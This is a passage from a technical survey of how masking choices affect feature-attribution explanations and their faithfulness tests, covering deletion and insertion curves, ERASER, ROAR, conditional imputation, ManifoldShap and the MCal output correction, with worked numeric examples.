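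The large distances for black and gray may have a simple explanation. If the question is whether a picture contains a dog, the correct answer for a black picture is "no". The model may be responding correctly to an image without a dog, whereas the analyst wanted its output when it has no information about the image. For blur, some of the distance may instead come from shapes that are still visible.

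These differences hardly affected which answers seemed most dependent on the wording. The scores from blocked attention had a rank correlation of at least 0.947 with those from each other method. But the choice of method did change the level of the scores, and on average the model's wrong answers seemed to follow the wording with blocked attention and to go against it with a black image. An auditor who only wants to find the most suspicious answers could therefore use any of the six methods here, but the choice matters if the auditor flags every score above zero. The averages for wrong answers are rough because there were so few questions, and Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues compared the methods on only one model.

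### Switching off parts of a network

Researchers face the same choice when they switch off an internal component of a model, such as an attention head, to find out what it does. Zero ablation replaces the component's output with zeros. If the output is always either 10 or 12, the information lies in the difference of 2, but a zero changes the output by at least 10 and can disrupt later layers that depend on its usual level. Mean ablation would insert the average, 11, which removes the information and stays close to normal values. However, if a component outputs either −5 or 5, the average is 0, a value that never occurs. Resampled ablation copies the component's output from another input, so the network always produces the value for some input. The copied value may still clash with the outputs of the other components, which come from the original input, just as an interventional draw can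 combine a man's record with a pregnancy. The result also depends on which input is used, so researchers have to average over many inputs.

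## Tests of faithfulness that also use masks

Explanations can change with the choice of mask, so researchers need a way to check which ones are faithful. Most of the usual checks also hide parts of the input and run the model again, so a model's odd outputs on masked inputs can distort both an explanation and the test of it.

### Removing features in order of importance

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, proposed two tests that are now standard for images. Deletion removes features from the complete input, starting with the one the explanation ranks highest, and tracks the probability of the predicted class. If the ranking is good, the probability should fall early, so a small area under the curve counts as a good score. Insertion starts from a masked input and restores the features in the same order, and here a large area is good. If D is the set of all d features and T_k contains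 the k highest-ranked ones, the areas are

$$\text{Del} = \frac1d\sum_{k=1}^{d}\frac{v(D\setminus T_{k-1})+v(D\setminus T_k)}{2}, \qquad \text{Ins} = \frac1d\sum_{k=1}^{d}\frac{v(T_{k-1})+v(T_k)}{2}.$$

The model in the "not bad" example returns 70 for the full review, 40 for "not" alone, 10 for "bad" alone and 50 for two blanks. Occlusion and the Shapley value both rank "not" first. Deleting the words in that order gives 70, 10 and 50, an area of 35. Inserting them gives 50, 40 and 70, an area of 50. The opposite ranking scores 50 on deletion and 35 on insertion, so it does worse on both tests.

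The scores depend on what replaces the missing pixels. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that if an oval piece of a photograph appears on a plain background, a classifier may classify it as a balloon. They therefore insert pixels into a blurred copy of the image. For deletion, they use a constant color because the aim is "to fool the classifier as quickly as possible" and a good classifier can infer what is behind a small blur. But if the constant color itself disrupts the classifier, that disruption improves the explanation's score.

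*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) recommends deletion over insertion because deletion starts from the real image, while insertion starts from a baseline far from it. This advantage is limited to the early steps, since half of a deletion curve comes from images that have lost more than half their pixels.

For text, *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for explanations of language models, uses two related measures. If r is the set of words that an explanation selects,

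$$\text{comprehensiveness} = v(D) - v(D\setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = v(D) - v(r).$$

A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness, because removing the selected words should lower the model's confidence, and low sufficiency, because those words alone should nearly reproduce the output. Selecting "not" gives a comprehensiveness of 70 − 10 = 60 and a sufficiency of 70 − 40 = 30, while selecting "bad" gives 30 and 60. For explanations that score every word, ERASER averages the results over several cutoffs, from the top 1% of words to the top 50%.

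### Predicting the output on new masks

Methods such as LIME and SPEX fit a simpler function g, called a surrogate, to the model's outputs on masked inputs. Researchers can then test how well g predicts the outputs f(m) on masks that were not used for the fit:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_m \bigl(f(m)-g(m)\bigr)^2}{\sum_m \bigl(f(m)-\bar f\bigr)^2},$$

where f̄ is the average output. Kang and colleagues, who tested SPEX in this way, call the measure faithfulness. Butler and colleagues use it for ProxySPEX, with 1,000 masks per input.

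The best surrogate without an interaction term predicts 52.5 for the full review, "not bad", 57.5 for "not" alone, 27.5 for "bad" alone and 32.5 for two blanks. Each prediction is off by 17.5, so the squared errors sum to 1,225. The squared distances of the outputs from their average sum to 1,875, so R² is 1 − 1,225/1,875, or about 0.35. A surrogate with an interaction term fits all four outputs exactly, so its R² is 1.

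Some researchers treat a good fit on masked inputs as evidence that an explanation describes the model correctly. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026), which proposes standards for evaluating interpretability methods, says that SPEX's better fit verifies its "descriptive accuracy".

### How the test repeats the explanation's errors

A perfect R² is compatible with opposite explanations. In the review example, changing the blank symbol changed the Shapley value of "bad" from −5 to 5, but a surrogate with an interaction term has an R² of 1 with either symbol. Testing the surrogate on new masks shows whether it has overfitted the original sample of masks. Because the new masks contain the same blank symbol, the test does not show whether outputs on masked text reveal anything about how the model handles the full text.

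For a single word, comprehensiveness equals the occlusion score. Occlusion therefore always selects the word with the highest comprehensiveness, however strange the model's outputs for blanked inputs are. If the model returned 5 for "not" followed by a blank, occlusion would rank "bad" first, with a score of 65 against 60. Deletion would also favor that ranking, with an area of 32.5 against 35 for the other. Both the explanation and the test result would have changed because of an output unrelated to any real review.

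In published comparisons, methods based on masks often do well on these tests. RISE, which Petsiuk and colleagues introduced along with their tests, rates a pixel by the average class probability over random masks that leave it visible. For a ResNet-50 classifier, it scored 0.108 on deletion and 0.727 on insertion. Grad-CAM, which uses the network's internal signals instead of masks, did worse on both, with 0.123 and 0.677. In ERASER, LIME beat gradients, attention weights and random scores on comprehensiveness and sufficiency in six of seven datasets, but it agreed best with human-marked evidence in only two.

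A method could score well on these tests by describing how the model reacts to masks, and the tests cannot separate this from faithfulness to the original prediction. Still, the results don't show that RISE and LIME are unfaithful, because agreement with people measures plausibility. Methods based on masks may really be better, though using masks doesn't guarantee a good score. Occlusion with a sliding square did worse than Grad-CAM on both image tests.

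Some scores clearly reflect the model's reaction to fragments. In one ERASER dataset of long clinical trial reports, keeping only randomly chosen words gave an average sufficiency of −0.026. This means the model was, on average, slightly more confident in its answer when given scattered words than when given the whole report.

### When random explanations do equally well

Jain and colleagues tested LIME explanations by removing the highest-ranked patches of each image and counting how often the predicted label changed. They again blacked out patches for ResNet-50 and dropped tokens for the vision transformer ViT-S. They compared each network's own explanations with those from a copy trained with a different random seed, those from the other type of network, and random rankings.

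For ResNet-50, all four kinds of explanation changed the predictions at roughly the same rate. Because of missingness bias, black patches disrupt this network almost wherever they fall, so the test could not distinguish the network's own explanations from random ones. For ViT-S, its own explanations changed the most predictions, followed by those of the copy. ResNet-50's explanations and the random ones changed few.

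After Jain and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 on images with missing patches, its own explanations also did best on the test. But retraining changed both the explanations and the network's response to the test, so this experiment can't show which of them had been the problem.

The random rankings are a useful control because they use the same mask as the other explanations. ViT-S's explanations beat both the random rankings and the copy's explanations, so they must contain some information about that particular network. But LIME and the test both dropped tokens, so some of this information may be about how the network responds to missing tokens.

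### Remove and retrain

Deletion tests are confounded because accuracy can fall either when the model loses information or when the altered images are unfamiliar. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) showed how large the second effect can be in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. (This is Sara Hooker, not the Giles Hooker of the permutation experiments.) Their ResNet-50 classified 76.7% of intact ImageNet photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average color, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs altered this way reached 63.5%. Most of the information needed was therefore still in the images, but the original network could not use it.

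Their proposed test, ROAR (remove and retrain), builds on this result. For each explanation method, the analyst ranks the pixels of every training and test image, replaces the highest-ranked share with the average color, and trains a new network from scratch. The lower the new network's accuracy, the better the explanation method. Hooker and colleagues tested 18 methods on three image collections, training five networks for each setting. Plain gradients and two other common methods did no better than random rankings, although they had seemed to work in tests without retraining. Two methods that combine many noisy gradients, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, did much better than random.

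Retraining solves one problem but creates another, because the retrained network is not the one that the explanations describe. *GANMEX* (2020) therefore treats ROAR as a measure of how well a method finds the key features of a dataset. Suppose that two features are always equal and a model returns the first. If we remove either feature and retrain, the new model can use the other and stay perfectly accurate. So ROAR gives the same score to an explanation that highlights the feature the original model uses and one that highlights the feature it ignores.

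Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that ROAR evaluates a different model from the original. They argue that if accuracy falls, the removed inputs were very likely informative to the original model. They add that removing more features will eventually reveal redundancy, because accuracy drops once the last copy of the redundant information is gone. This can show that a group of features matters, but not which of them the original model used.

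Hase and colleagues raise a similar objection to tests that use a separate evaluation model trained on masked inputs. They also point out that ROAR evaluates a large set of explanations at once, so it cannot be used to check whether the explanation of a single prediction is faithful.

ROAR scores also depend on the shape of the removed area. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) removed half of each bird photograph in a collection, without using any information about the model. The retrained networks reached 71.0% accuracy when the removed half was scattered random pixels, but only 28.2% when it was a single random rectangle. Because ROAR treats lower accuracy after retraining as evidence of a better explanation, the random rectangle scores far better than the random pixels.

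Song and colleagues found that blurring an explanation's heat map, which makes the removed area less scattered, improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons. Blurring cannot add information about the model, but it may remove noise from the map, so the better scores may be correct. The rectangles are stronger evidence against ROAR because neither random ranking contains any information about the model. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad tend to remove whole objects, so part of these methods' advantage may come from the shape of the areas they remove.

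### Optimizing for the test

If removal tests measured faithfulness, an analyst could find the best explanation by searching for the one with the best score. Hase and colleagues searched text inputs for the sets of words with the best sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores. Their local search beat the next-best method by up to 5.4 points on sufficiency and 17 points on comprehensiveness. None of the other methods, including LIME, consistently beat a random search that used the same amount of compute.

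In *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) optimize insertion and deletion curves for images. Their method, Ra-NEM, trains a second network to rank the pixels so that the classifier keeps its original prediction when given only the top k. Each training step uses random values of k and fills the rest of the image with zeros, a blur or random noise. On 1,000 photographs, Ra-NEM's insertion score minus its deletion score averaged 0.494 across four classifiers, compared with 0.422 for RISE. Ra-NEM ranked first on three of the classifiers and fifth on the other.

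In a check on one classifier, Ra-NEM also outperformed RISE and a gradient method whether the test used noise, zeros or a blur. But Ra-NEM had trained with all three, so this does not show that it would keep its advantage with an unfamiliar replacement. A more informative check used no masks. Møller and colleagues gave the classifiers random weights, and the new explanations had an average correlation of only 0.05 with the originals. Ra-NEM's rankings therefore depend on what the classifier has learned and do not just outline the main object. Faithfulness requires this dependence, but many wrong explanations would pass the same check.

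### The right output by a different route

*Beyond Output Faithfulness* (Zhang and McMillan, 2025) shows that a masked image can produce the right output through a different internal computation, which the paper calls pathway rerouting. For each photograph, Zhang and McMillan optimized a series of masks to keep the classifier's original prediction strong with as little as a tenth of the image visible. The resulting rankings had an average insertion score of 0.849 for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, compared with 0.566 for the best existing method they tested. The same rankings had the worst deletion score of all.

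To find out whether the masked images used the original computation, Zhang and McMillan looked at channels, the separate signals within a layer of the network. For each intact photograph, they switched off channels near the end of the network, always choosing the one whose loss reduced the predicted class's probability the most, until that probability had halved. They then repeated the insertion test with those channels off and calculated

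$$\rho = \frac{\text{insertion score with the channels off}}{\text{insertion score with the channels on}}.$$

If the model uses the same channels for the masked images as for the original photograph, ρ should be low. On ResNet-50, it was 0.82 for the optimized masks but between 0.38 and 0.46 for the other methods compared. Switching off the same number of random channels left the scores almost unchanged. With the optimized masks, the model was therefore getting the right answer largely without the channels that had mattered for the original photograph.

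Zhang and McMillan also applied the optimization to completely black images. For 97.1% of the target classes, the mask pattern alone was enough to make ResNet-50 predict that class.

These experiments show that a high insertion score does not guarantee a faithful explanation, but not that ordinary explanations have the same fault. RISE, which also uses masks, had the lowest ρ of the methods compared on ResNet-50, at 0.38. The measure also has limits, because switching off a channel is another kind of mask and can put the network in an unnatural state. For a vision transformer, where the researchers hid image patches instead of switching off channels, ρ was 0.45 for the optimized masks and slightly higher for two ordinary methods.

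### Limiting the test to familiar changes

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, build the problem of unfamiliar inputs into their definition of faithfulness. An attribution is faithful only for a stated set of changes to the input or to the model's internal variables, and it must meet two conditions. Agreement means that the attribution predicts the effect of each change to within a tolerance ξ:

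$$\bigl|\Delta_{\text{observed}} - \Delta_{\text{predicted}}\bigr| \le \xi.$$

Validity means that the model's training included such changes or prepared it for them in some other explicit way.

For "not bad", the occlusion scores agree perfectly for single words, but this is weak evidence because it is true by construction. The sum of the scores overstates the effect of hiding both words by 70 points. Validity adds a real requirement, because it fails if the review model never saw blanks in training.

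The validity condition can also exclude correct attributions. In the example with two features that are always equal, a model that returns the first doesn't use the second, so the second should score zero. But an analyst who gets that score by changing only the second feature has used an input that never occurred in training, so the attribution fails the condition. The definition is therefore better suited to explaining what a model learned from its data than to describing the function it computes.

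Madsen and colleagues work at Guide Labs, which trained a language model, Steerling-8B, to fill in masked words so that masked text would be familiar to it. Their scaling experiments measure how well models represent and use human-readable concepts such as "sports", not whether scores for input words are faithful. A model trained on masked text may also still fail to respond sensibly to some patterns of masks.

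### Tests with an independent answer

A non-circular test compares an explanation with something that does not come from masking. For example, an analyst can find pairs of real reviews that differ in one respect and check whether the explanation predicts the difference in the model's ratings. An analyst can also edit an input, provided the result is still an ordinary text. In the altered trolley problem, the negative scores for the last sentence suggested that deleting it would help Llama 3.2 3B, and deleting it did raise accuracy. However, real inputs cannot settle some questions, such as which of two features a model uses when the two are always equal.

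Another option is to use a model whose rule is known, as in Hooker and Mentch's simulation with ten features. Jain and colleagues mention a related 2021 proposal by Zhou and colleagues to alter a dataset so that a model can do well only by relying on known features.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues used data with a known rule to check ROAR itself. They generated 16 features and a label y from a hidden quantity z:

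$$x = \frac{a z}{10} + d\,\eta + \frac{\varepsilon}{10}, \qquad y = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } z > 0\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Here a and d are fixed lists of 16 numbers, η is noise shared by all the features, and ε is additional noise. Only the first four entries of a are nonzero, so only the first four features depend on z. The researchers fitted a linear model by least squares and tested the worst possible ranking, which put the twelve uninformative features first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as they removed those features, so an ordinary deletion test would have rated this ranking highly. With retraining, accuracy fell only once they began removing the four informative features.

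This is good evidence that ROAR can identify which features carry information about the label. But the twelve "uninformative" features reveal the shared noise η, and a least-squares model generally uses them to subtract that noise from the other four. Removing them without retraining leaves the noise in place, so the fall in accuracy correctly shows that the original model was using them. A retrained model can cancel the noise using only the four informative features. The ranking was therefore the worst possible guide to which features are informative about the label, but not to which features the model used. The researchers could have read the model's coefficients directly to see how it used each feature. To test whether an explanation is faithful, we need to know the rule the model follows, and knowing how the data were generated is not enough.

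## Ways to keep masked inputs in distribution

An analyst who distrusts a model's outputs on masked inputs has five main remedies: draw more realistic values for the hidden features, ignore masked inputs that look implausible, train the model on masked inputs, correct its outputs afterward, or fit new models without the hidden features. All five can make the outputs more sensible, but some replace the model the analyst set out to explain, and others change which question the explanation answers.

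### Estimating conditional distributions

Drawing hidden values from their distribution given the visible ones produces only masked inputs that could occur. The analyst then has to estimate the conditional value function for each subset of features. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (Olsen, Glad and colleagues, 2023) compares ways of doing this for tabular data.

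Sampling methods estimate the distribution of the hidden values given the visible ones, draw from it, run the model on each completed row and average the outputs. The simplest version draws from training rows that resemble the input in its visible features. When many features are visible, few rows are similar. If the analyst loosens the similarity threshold until every row qualifies, the draws no longer depend on the visible features, which makes them interventional.

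Parametric methods assume a family of distributions for the features. If two standardized Gaussian features have a correlation of 0.9 and the visible one is 1, the method draws the masked one from a Gaussian with mean 0.9 and standard deviation 0.44. A Gaussian copula keeps each feature's own distribution and assumes only that the dependence between features is Gaussian.

Generative methods learn the distribution without assuming a formula for it. One method fits a decision tree that groups rows by their visible features, then draws hidden values from the matching group, but it needs a new tree for every subset of features. Another trains a single neural network, called a variational autoencoder, to reconstruct randomly hidden values for all subsets.

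Regression methods estimate v(S) without sampling the hidden features. They run the model only on intact training rows, then fit a second model that predicts those outputs from the visible features. This works because the conditional expectation is the prediction that minimizes expected squared error. The analyst can fit a separate regression for each subset, or one surrogate for all of them with extra columns that mark which features are hidden. A poor regression still gives a wrong v(S), but the error can't come from the original model's behavior on inputs outside the training distribution, because the original model is never run on them.

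Olsen and colleagues first tested the estimators on eight simulated Gaussian features, for which they could calculate the true conditional Shapley values. Parametric methods were usually the most accurate, as expected when the assumed distribution is correct. With skewed, heavy-tailed features from a Burr distribution, the method that assumed a Burr distribution was the most accurate, the autoencoder was generally second, and the Gaussian method did worse. Independent draws worked well when the features were independent but were often the least accurate when dependence was strong. Separate regressions improved as dependence grew.

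True Shapley values are unknown for real data, so the researchers measured the average squared difference between the model's prediction for a row and the estimated v(S). Part of this difference is unavoidable because the visible features don't fully determine the prediction. That part is the same for every estimator, so a lower score means a better estimate, although the lowest possible score is unknown. The table gives results for selected methods, including projection pursuit regression, which adds up smooth functions of weighted combinations of features.

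| Estimator | Abalone age | Diabetes | Wine quality | Income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent draws | 8.68 | 0.196 | 0.145 | 0.041 |
| Gaussian copula | 1.22 | 0.127 | 0.107 | – |
| Autoencoder | 1.18 | 0.128 | 0.093 | 0.027 |
| Separate projection pursuit regressions | 1.17 | 0.126 | 0.129 | 0.032 |
| Separate random forests | 1.24 | 0.143 | 0.071 | 0.027 |
| Separate boosted trees | 1.19 | 0.135 | 0.082 | 0.026 |

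Regressions did best when they had the same form as the model being explained, which was a projection pursuit regression for abalone, a random forest for wine and boosted trees for income. The autoencoder was always close. But a bad conditional estimator can do worse than independent draws. On the income data, a surrogate neural network of the kind proposed in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* scored 0.085, about twice as bad.

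Keeping masked inputs in distribution can take a great deal of computing time. The income data have 14 features, which give 16,382 subsets besides the empty and full ones. Fitting separate random forests took 98 days of processor time, boosted trees took 35 days, and the autoencoder took five and a half. The general surrogates ran out of memory because their training table would have had 491 million rows.

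The choice of method also depends on how often the analyst needs explanations. In one simulation, the Gaussian method took about nine seconds per explanation, mostly to run a slow model on millions of completed rows. Separate projection pursuit regressions took under two minutes to train and then explained 250 predictions in half a second. But analysts must refit the regressions for every new model, while they can reuse an estimated distribution for any model of the same data.

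### Why a better imputer changes the question

Realistic replacements change the quantity being estimated, not just the accuracy of the estimate. The replacement values must depend on the visible features to keep the completed input plausible. Revealing a feature therefore changes the values drawn for the features still hidden, which can change v(S) even if the model ignores the revealed feature.

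The linear example shows how this happens. The model returns x1, both features equal 1, and their correlation is 0.9. Suppose a Gaussian imputer (a method that fills in missing values) works with an estimated correlation of r. With only the second feature visible, it fills in the first with an average of r, so v({2}) = r. The other values are v(∅) = 0 and v({1}) = v({1,2}) = 1, and the Shapley values are

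$$\phi_1 = 1 - \frac r2, \qquad \phi_2 = \frac r2.$$

A feature that the model does not use gets a higher score as the imputer becomes more accurate. Its score is 0 if the imputer ignores the correlation, 0.25 if the imputer underestimates the correlation at 0.5, and 0.45 if the imputer is perfect.

Generated images raise the same problem. Suppose a classifier uses only the tumor, but tumors usually come with swelling nearby. If the tumor is hidden and the swelling is visible, a good generator will often fill in the hidden region with a tumor. The classifier then predicts "tumor", and the explanation attributes part of that prediction to the swelling.

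Methods that hide a single feature from the complete input are an exception. If the model ignores that feature, the output stays the same whatever replaces it, so the score is zero. But a feature the model relies on heavily can also score close to zero if the other features predict it well.

### Restricted permutation

Permutation importance hides one feature at a time, so it belongs to this exception. Borgonovo and colleagues replace the free shuffle with one that respects the other features. For each feature under study, their procedure has five steps:

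1. Convert every column to normal scores, which are the values of a standard normal variable at the same quantiles. The median becomes 0 and the 10th percentile becomes −1.28.
2. Predict the feature's scores from the scores of all the other features, using a flexible regression.
3. Subtract the predictions from the actual scores, and shuffle these residuals among the rows.
4. Add each row's new residual to its own prediction.
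5. Convert the result back to the original scale by looking up the value at that quantile.

In the earlier random-forest example, a free shuffle moved a point from (0.1, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.9), a region with no data. With restricted shuffling, the first feature's score is −1.28, so the second's predicted score is 0.9 × −1.28 = −1.15. Adding a residual of 0.5 gives a new score of −0.65, which corresponds to a value of about 0.26. Reaching 0.9 would take a residual more than five standard deviations from zero.

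Fisher and colleagues earlier proposed shuffling residuals on the original scale, but that can push values outside the range of the data. Using normal scores avoids this because the last step always returns a value within that range.

Borgonovo and colleagues prove that the new rows have the same distribution as the original ones if the features follow a Gaussian copula. This condition matters because shuffling residuals assumes that they are interchangeable between rows. In a table with gender and pregnancy, pregnancy varies only among women, so the shuffle can give a man a pregnant woman's residual and produce a row for a pregnant man.

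In the ten-feature simulation, restricted shuffling brought the scores of the linear regression and the neural network close to the theoretical values, while the random forest's scores varied more. The researchers also converted the features to normal scores in the same way and then tried knockoffs, synthetic copies of the features that imitate their correlations. In theory, both procedures estimate the same quantity when the copula assumption holds. But in the Boston regression, the share of land zoned for large lots had an importance of 54 with knockoffs and 0.72 with shuffled residuals. This 75-fold difference suggests that the assumption fails for these data or that at least one estimate is poor.

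A third proposal is to change a feature's value only slightly. The method divides the feature's range into narrow intervals. For each input, it compares the model's outputs at the two ends of the interval containing the actual value, then averages the squared slopes. The altered inputs stay near real ones, and a feature the model ignores still scores zero. In the ten-feature simulation, this index gave the two correlated features the same importance as others with the same coefficient, as the unrestricted quantity should.

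Moving a feature's value only a short distance keeps inputs fairly realistic and mostly avoids giving credit to features the model doesn't use. However, the resulting scores measure only the model's sensitivity to small changes. They also depend on the width of the intervals, and a yes-or-no feature can't change by a small amount.

### Confidence intervals for conditional importance

Estimates of conditional importance usually come without error bars. Gnasso (2026), in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, derives confidence intervals for a measure that covers a whole dataset. The value of a subset is minus the average squared error when the conditional expectation stands in for the prediction:

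$$V(S) = -\mathbb{E}\bigl[(f(X) - v(S;X))^2\bigr].$$

This equals the variance that the subset explains minus the total variance of f. Subtracting a constant doesn't affect Shapley values, so the importance scores are the same as Owen and Prieur's Shapley effects.

Gnasso estimates them by fitting the distribution of the features on part of the data and computing each row's contribution on the rest, rotating the parts until every row has a contribution. The average contribution is the estimate, and the spread of the contributions gives the interval.

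Because v(S; X) is an average of a limited number of random draws, squaring its error adds the variance of the sampling noise to the result. With 20 draws, this would make every importance score 5% too high on average. Gnasso corrects for this by splitting the draws into two halves, calculating an error from each, and multiplying the two errors together. The noise in the two halves is independent, so it cancels on average.

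Gnasso tested the intervals on 500 rows with five independent Gaussian features and a linear model. Over 100 repetitions, the 95% intervals contained the true value between 91% and 96% of the time, depending on the feature. These rates are consistent with the 95% target, but with only 100 repetitions, each could be off by about four percentage points in either direction by chance. Independent features are also the easiest case, because there is no dependence between them to estimate wrongly.

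If the assumed family of distributions is wrong, the interval centers on the wrong value, and more data narrows it without correcting the bias. Gnasso proves that this bias is at most proportional to the square root of the KL divergence between the true dependence structure and the closest one in the assumed family, but analysts seldom know that divergence.

A precise interval for a feature's importance does not show whether the model uses that feature. In the linear example, the unused feature's importance is 0.405 of the variance, so with enough data its interval would exclude zero. Gnasso mentions that Whitehouse and colleagues worked on intervals for interventional scores in the same year.

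### Restricting the calculation to plausible inputs

ManifoldShap, the method proposed in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, keeps the interventional draws but ignores the implausible ones. The analyst chooses a region Z of inputs where the model's behavior matters, and the value function is

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S),\, X \in Z\bigr] = \frac{\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\,\mathbf 1(X \in Z) \mid do(X_S = x_S)\bigr]}{P\bigl(X \in Z \mid do(X_S = x_S)\bigr)}.$$

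The indicator 𝟏 equals 1 for inputs in the region Z and 0 for all others. In the simplest case, the analyst fills in the hidden features with values from random rows, discards combinations outside Z and averages the model's output over the rest. For example, if the only visible feature is an age of 12, a sensible Z excludes combinations with a driver's license.

The region could contain all inputs whose probability density exceeds a threshold, or be the smallest region that holds a given share of the data, such as 99.9%. Another option is to train a classifier to tell real rows from altered ones. Once the classifier is trained, the only extra step is to weight the usual interventional draws by its output.

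ManifoldShap guarantees that if two models differ by at most δ inside the region, their value functions differ by at most δ, whatever the models output elsewhere. Even conditional attributions lack this guarantee, because conditional draws can fall in rare parts of the data outside the region. The paper also proves that, among methods that average over random inputs and have this kind of guarantee, ManifoldShap's distribution is as close as possible to the interventional one.

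The Shapley axioms still hold for v, but some of their consequences for the model f become weaker:

- The scores add up to the prediction minus the average output within Z, instead of the overall average.
- A combination of two models gets the same combination of their scores, as before.
- Two features that f treats alike get equal scores at equal values if the data's density and the region also treat them alike.
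- The paper guarantees a score of zero for an unused feature if the region is a product of separate ranges, one per feature, and the unused feature's range contains all its values.

The last condition is the most restrictive because a region that meets it never excludes an input based on the unused feature, so it cannot remove unrealistic combinations that involve that feature. When features are correlated, a region that does remove these combinations usually brings back some credit for unused features.

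In the linear example with ρ = 0.9, x = (1, 1) and a model that returns x1, let Z be the smallest region that contains 99.9% of the data. If only the second feature is visible, the first must lie between −0.66 and 2.46 to stay in Z. Its average over that range is 0.41, so ManifoldShap gives the unused second feature half of that, about 0.20. If Z contains only 90% of the data, the score rises to 0.36. Both scores lie between the interventional score of 0 and the conditional score of 0.45. When two binary features are always equal, Z contains only (0,0) and (1,1), and ManifoldShap gives each feature 0.25, as conditional attributions do.

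The paper's experiment uses a similar setup, with a correlation of 0.85 and an outcome equal to the first feature. The researchers explained 500 examples and counted how often the unused second feature received the larger score. This happened in none of the cases with interventional attributions, 4% with ManifoldShap and more than 30% with conditional attributions. They then added five times the second feature to the model's output, but only outside the region that holds 99.9% of the data. After this change, the second feature received the larger score in more than half of the cases with interventional attributions and about 10% with ManifoldShap. ManifoldShap's scores are guaranteed not to change if the region is exactly right, so the rise from 4% to about 10% probably reflects errors in estimating the region.

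In a second test, on records of defendants and of American communities, a classifier relied only on race for realistic inputs and only on two made-up columns for unrealistic ones. ManifoldShap ranked race first for most examples and never ranked a made-up column first. Interventional and conditional attributions both ranked a made-up column first more often than race. The conditional attributions did so because the made-up columns were correlated with race. This test favors ManifoldShap, because the paper uses the same region Z to build the deceptive classifier and to explain it, while an auditor would have to guess where the model's behavior changes.

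Sparse data are another difficulty. If one draw in a thousand lands in the region, 1,000 draws leave only about one output to average. The researchers also warn that when the data occupy a thin part of the input space, the scores measure less accurately what the model does with each input. Free draws also cause the most trouble in such cases.

### Training on masked inputs

A developer can also bring masked inputs into the training distribution by training the model on them. For each text in a training batch, Hase and colleagues add a masked copy with the same label. The copy keeps a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the words.

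Accuracy fell by an average of 0.7 percentage points on intact texts but rose by as much as 22.9 points on masked texts. The choice of replacement rule then made almost no difference, except that blocked attention and zero embeddings still differed by 2.2 points with 80% of the tokens hidden.

Explanations of the new models often scored worse on the usual tests. When Hase and colleagues used random search to find the most important words on SNLI, the sufficiency score was about 17 points worse for the new models than for ordinary ones. They argue that this is no reason to prefer ordinary models, because fragments can push an ordinary model's confidence to an extreme without containing much evidence.

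Their method suits a developer who will deploy the mask-trained model, since the explanation then describes the model in use. It doesn't explain a model already in service. Hase and colleagues also acknowledge that the method can't fully remove the influence of the random seed. The training copies hide at least half of the words, so a long text with only one or two words hidden is still somewhat out of distribution.

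Training on masks can also change which features the model uses. The best prediction for a masked text is the probability of each label given the visible words, so training pushes the model's outputs on masked texts toward conditional expectations. Suppose two binary features are always equal and the original model returns the first. A mask-trained model has to learn to use the second when the first is hidden. Each feature then scores 0.25, which is correct for the mask-trained model but not for the original.

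Architectures that can drop image patches or block attention to words avoid artificial content without extra training. But an input with gaps is still unusual for a model that has seen only complete ones, which may be why dropping patches or blocking attention sometimes increased missingness bias on medical data. Training on masked inputs did not always help either. After Sridhar and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on masked questions, its bias on MedQA rose slightly, from 0.161 to 0.170.

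### Correcting the outputs with MCal

MCal, Sridhar and colleagues' method, leaves the model alone and corrects its outputs. A classifier produces one raw score, or logit, per class before converting the scores to probabilities. If z is the list of logits for a masked input, MCal replaces it with

$$R(z) = Wz + b,$$

where W is a square matrix of weights and b is a list of constants. With four classes, that is only 20 numbers to fit.

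For example, suppose a model gives a masked scan logits of 1 for "tumor" and 2 for "healthy", or a 27% probability of a tumor. If black patches typically lower the tumor logit by 2, MCal can add 2 back through b, which raises the probability to 73%.

To fit W and b, the analyst runs the model on pairs of intact and masked inputs. The objective is

$$\min_{W,b}\; \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\mathrm{CrossEntropy}\bigl(R(f(x')),\, \mathrm{Class}(f(x))\bigr)\Bigr],$$

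where x′ is the masked version of x, and Class(f(x)) is the model's own prediction for the intact input. Cross-entropy is a standard loss that is small when the corrected output gives that class a high probability. No true labels are needed.

The loss is convex in the logits, and the corrected logits are linear in W and b, so the loss is also convex in W and b. Every local minimum is therefore a global minimum, and standard optimization finds the best correction of this form for the training pairs. This guarantee doesn't extend to new inputs. With many classes and few examples, MCal can fit the training pairs perfectly without improving predictions on other inputs.

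Missingness bias grows with the share of hidden features, so Sridhar and colleagues recommend fitting a separate correction for each level of masking. Separate corrections reduced the average bias on chest X-rays from 0.170 to 0.009, compared with 0.027 after fine-tuning the whole model on masked images. On the breast cancer records, they reduced it from 0.102 to almost zero, compared with 0.006 for fine-tuning. Fine-tuning did better on the brain scans. A single correction for all levels usually did worse than fine-tuning, so the advantage on the X-rays and breast cancer records comes partly from fitting a separate correction for each level.

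Fitting MCal took seconds in the researchers' tests of different training-set sizes, and MCal did not reduce the classifiers' accuracy on intact inputs. An analyst needs the model's logits but not its weights, so the method works for some commercial models available only over the internet.

Sridhar and colleagues also report that LIME and SHAP explanations of the corrected brain-scan classifier had better sufficiency scores. This is weak evidence of better explanations, because the correction's objective and the sufficiency score both reward masked outputs that keep the original prediction. The correction could improve the score even if the ranking of the patches stayed the same.

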